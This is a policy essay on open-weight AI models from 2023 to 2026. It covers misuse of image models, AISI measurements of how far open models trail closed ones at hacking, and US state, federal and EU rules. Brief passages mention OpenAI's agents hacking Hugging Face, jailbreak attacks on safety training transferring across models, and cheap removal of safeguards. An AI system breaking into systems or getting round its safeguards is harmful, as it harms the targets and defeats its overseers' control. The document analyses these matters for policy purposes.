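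The fourth safety study shows why people disagree about the value of such work. Researchers used Vicuna and Llama 2 to develop attacks on models' safety training and found that the attacks also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Kapoor and colleagues count this as research that open weights made possible, and closed developers could use the results to improve their defences. Seger and colleagues cite the same study as a danger, because publishing one company's model had exposed the weaknesses of others. Both readings are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how quickly the closed developers fixed the problem, which neither paper measures.

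Some safety research does not need model weights. According to Seger and colleagues, researchers can test a model's behavior through an interface, and some interfaces allow further training, although several experts found these too limited. Interpretability research needs nearly complete access, but in 2023 its methods did not work well enough on the largest models for publishing those models' weights to help much.

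The listed research also used models such as GPT-2, Pythia and the Llama series, which were not the most powerful available at the time. Requiring licences only for a few frontier models would not have affected most of this research. The research is therefore a weaker argument against a high compute threshold than against a low one.

Safety researchers still need model weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, says that some of its own safety research requires them. AISI also warns about the risks of open release, so it has little reason to exaggerate this need.

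### Documented misuse

The clearest harm has come from image models, which people have used to make fake sexual pictures of others. Some of this harm would have happened anyway, because people were making such pictures long before Stable Diffusion, first with photo-editing software and later with simpler AI tools. By 2020, one automated Telegram account had produced more than 100,000 fake sexual images of women.

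Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to the problem of non-consensual sexual images. People could adapt the models to depict a particular person, and others with no technical skill could then use the adapted versions. Stability AI's filters did not stop this, and there were several documented cases with real victims. Defence was also difficult, because the models run on ordinary laptops and existing copies would stay in use even if later models were safer. The researchers thought it more practical to act against models made for this purpose and against the sites that spread the pictures.

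The study of child sexual abuse images found that, in 2023, photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of those on the forums it examined. Most of the computer-generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion. Even a small share can do serious damage, because investigators must spend time working out which pictures show a real child who needs help.

These cases contradict the simplest version of the campaign's claim, that openness makes technology safer. They also give little support to a compute threshold, because image models of this kind need far less computation than the thresholds governments considered. A licence designed for frontier language models would not have covered the models behind the best-documented harm from open weights.

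Evidence about language models is harder to interpret. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them. This shows that closed models attract dangerous users too, but Anthropic knew about these users because they had to go through its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

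Counts of known incidents therefore probably understate the risk of open models. LeCun told the Senate in 2023 that harm from open language models had not materialised, but there may have been harm that nobody was in a position to see.

### What developers tested before release

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to test the danger of an open release. Between February and November 2019 it published GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, waiting between releases to see whether people misused the smaller ones. It mainly feared mass-produced disinformation, and it found no evidence of misuse. The process was close to the staged release that Seger and colleagues later recommended, except that each version of GPT-2 became permanently available.

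Meta tested the chat version of Llama 2 more intensively, but Seger and colleagues wanted developers to consider what a model could become after users had altered it. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its staff trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. This was a real test of marginal risk, but OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, ran the test and chose the baseline itself.

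Governments have begun to run their own tests. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by the 27th. The two institutes published their results on the 23rd. They could warn defenders a few days before the planned release, but they had no power to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted this sort of gap in their argument about enforcement.

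### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open models were behind the best closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose because each was a candidate for the most capable open model at hacking when it came out.

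One test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were feasible for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task.

The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. AISI then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well and compared release dates.

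| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI summarised this as a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. That estimate leaves out DeepSeek's result on the network attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time at hacking, so DeepSeek was further behind than the estimate suggests. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer such tests and because a model can get stuck either from lacking a hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

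The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with the open model. AISI said that safeguards barely hindered its tests. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tried to maximize their performance.

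The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so the results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-run company.

The gap between open and closed models may be wider on the hardest tasks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes how AISI and its American partner tested Kimi K3 on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, with none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the best closed models averaged 20.

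Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares a newer model, GLM-5.3, with closed models on an index of hacking tests. His estimate overlaps with AISI's, and the two used different tests, so they don't establish that the gap has grown. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months.

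AISI treated the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, took the result to mean that the difference between AI that companies can control and AI that nobody can control was shrinking. Anthropic sells closed models, but Clark's reading follows from AISI's figures. The most capable models in AISI's tests had always been closed, although Google's "no moat" memo had predicted in 2023 that open models would overtake them.

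### How stronger models change the baseline

An open model that trails the best closed models by six months can still add risk, because attackers cannot use the closed models freely. AISI and its American partner tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. An open model that is worse than Claude in a laboratory may therefore be the best one a criminal can easily use. The marginal risk of releasing it is its advantage over what that criminal could get before, which the gap with the frontier does not measure.

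Earlier open models also complicate the baseline. Kimi K3 scored only eight points more than GLM-5.2 on the Chrome test, so measured against GLM-5.2, its release added little. The next model might add another eight. Each step could look acceptable while the total risk became much larger. Regulators could avoid this by measuring against a baseline from a fixed date, or against what defenders can cope with, as Seger and colleagues in effect did when they worried about absolute danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would reserve the most intensive checks for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. On AISI's hacking tests, no open model up to July 2026 would have qualified.

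Frontier models have become much more capable. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models carried out their own security research and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier tests. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the pace of progress since April "striking".

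The test had serious limits. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

Zero Energy casts doubt on Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Their conclusion that open models added little risk in this area was sound for Llama 2, but it would be unsafe to apply it to an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Such a model would, however, also help defenders find their own weaknesses first.

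In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that autumn, which people had begun calling "Black October" and which included one in the software platform GitLab. He thought the strain on emergency responders suggested that the system was working, with more people patching the internet. But the number of disclosures doesn't show whether the people who found the flaws used open or closed models, and attackers can use a published flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

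The campaign's claim that defenders need open models has become stronger since 2023, because Hugging Face had to rely on them in an emergency. The claim that outsiders need weights for some kinds of research has also held up. Mozilla's general claim that access makes technology safer has not held up. It was already wrong about fake sexual images, and for hacking it depends on whether defenders act faster than attackers. Seger and colleagues were right that dangerous abilities would grow quickly, but those abilities have appeared first in closed models, which gives defenders some warning.

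They cannot be sure how much warning they will get. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers in September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open developers would match the large jumps closed models had made since April. Kimi K3's failure on the hardest Chrome test suggests they may need longer.

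## What became of the rules in the United States, 2024 to 2026

By December 2026, no American law required a developer to get an official's approval before training or publishing a model. But California, New York and Illinois had all adopted a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. They attached mostly disclosure duties to it and added a revenue test that exempts small firms from the heavier duties.

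### The Commerce Department's advice on open weights

Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department gave the job to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which opened a consultation on 26 February with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA allowed a month for comments and received 332. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July.

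NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and leaving them alone or promoting them. It decided against restrictions because there was too little evidence about marginal risk to justify them. A ban would also have stopped researchers from gathering that evidence, and might have pushed talent and investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing models, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy, because the government would have struggled to notice dangers as they developed.

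Under the monitoring plan, officials would list specific risks and choose indicators for each, with a level at which they would consider acting. They would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Because nobody can withdraw a published ability, restrictions work best before an open model has it. NTIA therefore wanted the government to test the strongest closed models as an early warning. The British AI Security Institute later measured a runway of four to seven months for hacking, which is very little time to detect a danger, agree on a rule and enforce it. NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

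NTIA kept licensing before release on its list of possible future responses, along with letting the public use certain models only through a company's servers and ordering platforms to take down restricted weights. It thought such measures would burden open developers heavily and "should require significant evidence of risk". It largely agreed with Heim and Koessler that a threshold based on a count of operations could be a first filter. But it warned that any threshold goes out of date, citing Llama 3 8B, which has too few parameters to meet the order's definition but beat Llama 2 70B on several tests.

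The report was good news for supporters of open models, and the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024) welcomed it the same day. But NTIA also wrote that the evidence could not rule out a future need for restrictions, and that proof of a danger might appear only after a model's release.

### California's SB 1047

While NTIA was collecting comments, the fight over thresholds moved to California. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. One of its sponsors was Encode Justice, the youth organisation that had called for federal licensing the previous October.

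A developer would not have needed permission, but it would have had to write a safety plan, test the model and hire auditors. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer would have judged that risk itself, and the state's attorney general could have challenged its judgement in court. An open developer would also have had to consider what others might do to the model after downloading it.

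The AI Alliance objected to the shutdown duty on the grounds that nobody can switch off a copy of a model on somebody else's machine. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August that the bill would also hurt universities, because companies would hesitate to publish models that academics rely on. Andreessen Horowitz had funded Li's startup, but her argument about universities did not depend on that.

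Wiener amended the bill several times. He limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, which answered the Alliance's strongest objection. Under the amended bill, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would take over responsibility for the result. In August he dropped a planned regulatory agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care".

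Even after these changes, an open developer could be held liable for harm done with a cheaply modified copy of its model. Suppose a criminal had spent $1,000 removing the safeguards from a covered Meta model and then used it to attack a power grid. The altered model would still have counted as a derivative of Meta's, and a court could have asked whether Meta had taken reasonable care before publishing the original. Supporters thought this was right because only Meta could have prevented the release.

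The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered (Michigan Public, 2024), so a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in The Hill). Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill would mostly have required companies to have, publish and follow a safety policy.

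Newsom's reasoning resembled Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds. The outcome favored open developers, but the reasoning could also be used against them. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a regulator has a reason to examine more models, including many that universities and startups publish. Newsom did not mention open models in his message. Closed developers, including OpenAI and Google, had also fought the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Anthropic thought the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

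### The repeal of Biden's order and the Action Plan

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty in Biden's order that would have required quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. It never finished the rule. Republicans had promised in their platform that summer to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

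The outgoing administration had created one more federal threshold the week before. Its rule on exports of AI technology would have required companies to get a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. The rule expressly exempted published weights, and Commerce officials wrote that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open model, since restricting it would achieve little when a better one was free to download. Trump's Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025.

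In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, promised to help startups and academics get computing power, and called for small businesses to adopt open models. The main reason it gave was that open models could become global standards, so the United States needed leading ones "founded on American values". The plan kept government testing of powerful models for security risks but had no equivalent of NTIA's advice to prepare for restrictions on open weights.

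### Thresholds in state law

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on regulating the most advanced models. Wiener used their report, which stressed transparency and incident reporting, to write a new bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he offered it as a blueprint for other states.

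New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois with SB 315 the next summer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because leading developers offer their models everywhere.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations |
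| Yearly revenue for the heavier duties | over $500 million | over $500 million | over $500 million |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes |
| Exemption for open weights | none | none, but some allowance in incident reports | none |

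*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, combines a compute test with a revenue test. A company that meets only the compute test must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it also earned more than $500 million the year before, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, for instance because the model gave expert help with a biological weapon.

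SB 53 settles one of the questions Hooker raised about Biden's order. The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass 10^26. A startup that does a little fine-tuning on someone else's very large open model is therefore not covered. Illinois's definition is less explicit on this point, but its revenue test would still exempt a startup from the heavier duties.

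California's legislators also wrote a version of marginal risk into the law. A danger doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can cite a chemistry textbook, but not an older open model that already gives the same dangerous answers. Without that limit, developers could use each release to excuse the next.

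None of the three laws forbids publishing weights. In California and Illinois, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so an open release triggers the same paperwork as the launch of a chatbot. A framework must explain how the company protects "unreleased" weights, which leaves Meta free to publish them. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul's signing terms, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allow a company that reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated outsider to explain the limits of what it knows. This is sensible because open developers cannot see what users do with their models.

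The duty to follow a published framework may matter more to developers that release their models' weights. If a company's framework promises to withhold the weights of any model that could help make a biological weapon, releasing such a model breaks the law. In 2023 Meta alone decided what it would release. Under SB 53 it still sets its own standard, but California can enforce it.

New York's law was tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the revenue test replaced a definition of large developers based on compute, and that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million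 to $1 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the 10^26 threshold stayed.

Illinois came closest to requiring permission. Under the version of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts. The state agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing, but it cannot refuse a statement because a model looks dangerous. The requirement is in effect a form of registration, and a company that has registered can release any model.

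The laws had little immediate effect on open models, since none was known to have passed 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, so a large Chinese company could fall under them. A state would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company that only posts files on a website.

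California's legislators expected the threshold to need changes, so from January 2027 a state department must review the definitions every year and take advice from the open-source community and others. The legislators also acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, which was Newsom's argument for the veto.

### Licensing returns to Congress

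In May 2025, before most state AI rules existed, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The question of federal rules remained open, and several senators had continued to propose that AI models need approval before release.

In April 2024 Angus King and three other senators proposed licences for frontier models, including one that would allow open release when the risk was low. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 licensing framework never became law. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill combined the compute threshold of Biden's order with the advance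 check that the order had lacked, though it did not call this a licence.

More proposals followed after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Like SB 1047's original shutdown duty, this power would not reach downloaded copies. By September, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). For open weights, blocking a release would be much more useful than shutting a model down, if officials acted in time.

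Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar revived the idea of full licensing in September with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would also need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models below that level. A new cabinet department would inspect the models before release, and people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill is stricter than anything Altman suggested in 2023 and covers both the development and deployment licences that Anderljung and colleagues described. It was still in committee that autumn.

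A narrower proposal got further. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft law that took its $500 million revenue test from the states. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that for three years it would have overridden state laws on developing models. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in one called the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the duties in this bill would depend on what a system can do. Developers would have to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review.

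The FRONTIER Act's licences are for reviewers, not developers. The non-profit Fathom (2026), which promotes this approach, says the government would license competing organisations to check developers' work and could revoke the licence of any that did so badly. An open developer would have to satisfy a reviewer that it had adequately reduced catastrophic risks. A reviewer who insisted on monitoring after release could make that impossible, so open developers have a strong interest in how the government defines "adequate".

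Leading companies had meanwhile asked for binding rules. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026. The next month Politico revealed a draft bill by Anthropic, under which the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Truthout reported in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* that only the Commerce Department could bring a case and only federal judges in Washington could halt the model. The test suits a closed model already causing trouble but fits an open release poorly, because the harm may come from a user who has not yet downloaded the file, and a judge would have to call that danger imminent before publication.

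Trump opposed binding rules. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord promising internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

### Limits on Chinese open models

In 2023 the debate in Washington was mostly about whether Meta should publish its weights, but DeepSeek's success in early 2025 shifted it to China. Hawley responded in January 2025 with a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics pointed out that it could have sent Americans to prison for downloading DeepSeek's model. Congress did not pass the bill.

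Most later proposals were meant to help the United States compete with Chinese open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. These checks would apply only to companies that accepted the deal.

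Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help once developers have published weights and lost control of them, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because Chinese companies need them to train models before they can publish any. In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against Chinese developers who rented restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This could slow the next Chinese open models without any rule about publishing weights.

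A direct ban or licence would also face a constitutional challenge. Some commenters to NTIA argued that publishing weights is protected speech, as some courts have held for software code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that Congress should build free-speech protections into any licensing regime.

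### How much the campaign achieved

Licensing failed in Congress, as most proposals do. None of the AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, even though some had broad support, and Obernolte himself called the process "frustratingly slow". It is therefore hard to credit opponents of licensing with stopping an idea that its own proponents had not introduced as a bill in 2023.

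The campaign's influence is clearest in the NTIA report, because the agency drew on public comments and judged open weights by their marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed five months earlier. The changes to SB 1047's shutdown duty are also good evidence, since they match what the AI Alliance had asked for. The veto is weaker evidence, because OpenAI and Google wanted it as much as Meta did, and Newsom signed a law with the same threshold a year later despite his stated reason for the veto. SB 53 left out the duty of care that open developers feared, but that change also suited every closed developer in California.

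Biden's order was repealed because Trump won the 2024 election. The investors in the campaign may have had some effect on this, because Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had organised the protest letter to Biden, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and named AI policy among their reasons. EleutherAI and Mozilla had no comparable access to Trump. But Trump had many other reasons to revoke Biden's orders, and he revoked dozens on the same day.

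Rivalry with China probably did more than any argument about safety or competition to put open models into the Action Plan. LeCun had made the geopolitical case for them in 2023, when senators could still worry mainly that China would benefit from American weights. That case was much easier to make by July 2025, because American companies were by then downloading Chinese weights.

That support might not survive a change in control of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, so New York and Illinois could keep any stricter rules. She was prepared to advance the bill without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

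## How the EU Act's open-source terms have worked, 2024 to 2026

Biden's reporting threshold lasted less than fifteen months, but the EU's is still in force. The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. The Act's terms for open models take up only a few paragraphs, and their effect depends largely on how the Commission interprets them.

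### What the Act excuses

The Act treats an AI system, such as a chatbot, separately from the model inside it. Article 2(12), as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, use a prohibited practice or come under Article 50, which requires chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to carry a label. The exemption covers an open-source tool for sorting holiday photographs, but not one for ranking job applicants, which is high-risk.

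The law firm Orrick called this exception "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). Its main limit has had little effect so far, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for model developers and exempts open-source developers from two. *Article 54* also exempts open-source developers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a developer must release the model under an open licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information.

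| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | yes | no | yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | yes | no | yes |
| EU representative, for foreign developers | yes | no | yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
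| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports, security | no | no | yes |

The two remaining duties concern data because, according to Recital 104 of the Act, an open release does not necessarily reveal what a developer trained on or whether it respected copyright. The developer's copyright policy must cover how it identifies and honors opt-outs from text and data mining.

Open models with systemic risk lose every exemption. The exemptions are based on the idea that a published model is already fairly transparent, but transparency does not make a dangerous model safe. A regulator worried about such a model also has a greater need for its documentation and for a contact in Europe.

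### Which licences count, and the charge of open-washing

The Act does not define a free and open-source licence in detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied that detail in July, two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

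The Commission considers a licence open-source only if it lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, require a separate licence for some commercial uses, or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama 2's licence had the last of these restrictions, with a threshold of 700 million users. Meta's download form might have been another obstacle because it asked for contact details, and the Commission treats a demand for personal data as a form of payment unless the developer uses the data solely to keep the model secure.

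The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative toward licences that ban certain uses. A developer may forbid uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. BLOOMZ, whose list of prohibited uses fails the Open Source Initiative's test, might pass the Commission's.

A developer also loses the exemption by making money from the model itself. Examples include charging businesses for a model that academics get free, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on a website that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Developers may sell premium versions and optional support, which settles the worry from 2023 that selling technical help might make a release commercial.

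The French consultancy inno3 argues in *Open source and AI* that the Act makes open-washing possible, because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of rebuilding the model. The paper gives LLaMA and Mistral 7B-Instruct as examples of supposedly open models with restrictive terms. The complaint about licences is weaker now that, under the guidelines, a user limit like Llama 2's disqualifies a model from the Act's open-source terms. Mistral 7B was a poor example, because Mistral released it under the Apache 2.0 licence.

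The complaint about data is stronger. A company can publish its weights, keep its data secret and still be exempt from documenting how it trained and tested the model. The hospital supplier that builds on the model may lose most from this. Businesses in its position can complain to the Commission about a developer that breaks the rules, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, but the supplier cannot complain about missing documents if the developer was not required to write them. The six organisations of 2023 had wanted to keep the documentation duty.

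Still, companies gain only modestly from open-washing, because providers of open models must also publish a summary of their training content. This is the duty a secretive company would most like to escape, but a group like EleutherAI can meet it with very little work because it already publishes its data. The Act therefore rewards open weights more than full openness, without letting companies hide their data entirely.

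### Which models count, and who answers for a modified one

The 2023 coalition had worried that the rules would treat every small research model like GPT-4. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The figure is only a guide. A chess program trained with ten times as much compute would not count, because it does not generate language, images or video.

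The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation. Its earlier examples had included models below 10^23 FLOP, but universities and research non-profits had trained these for research, and the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover. By the usual formula, LLaMA-7B (4.2 × 10^22 FLOP) falls below the threshold and the largest Llama 2 model falls above it.

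The Commission also said that different stages of one model's development count as one model. The snapshots of EleutherAI's Pythia are therefore not separate models, and Pythia is at most 16 models.

Fine-tuning rarely makes anyone a new provider, the Act's term for the person or company legally responsible for a model. Under the Commission's test, a modifier becomes one when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Stanford's fine-tuning for Alpaca used about 0.03 per cent of the original compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes, but a modifier of a systemic-risk model also takes on the heavier duties.

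This protects startups and hobbyists, but it also protects criminals who cheaply remove a model's safeguards. The Commission justified its test by reasoning that the original developer could not foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and consider them before publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model.

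### Llama 3.1 405B and a volunteer project

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk, so the model could not have qualified for the open-source exemption under any licence. Meta must meet every duty in the table's last column, but it has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model in July 2024, before the August 2025 cutoff.

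Meta would have to notify the Commission of a new model this size within two weeks of learning that it would exceed the threshold, which could be before training began. It could argue that the model was not among the most advanced, but it would bear the burden of proof, and the Commission would consider how far the model exceeded the threshold. The standard for "most advanced" rises over time, so this argument would be stronger for an old design than for a new one. Citing safeguards would not help, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

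Meta would find it hardest to meet the duty to keep assessing and reducing the risks for as long as the model is in use, because it can't monitor or fix other people's copies. A company that fine-tuned the model would take over responsibility only if it used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model, so in practice Meta would remain responsible for almost every version.

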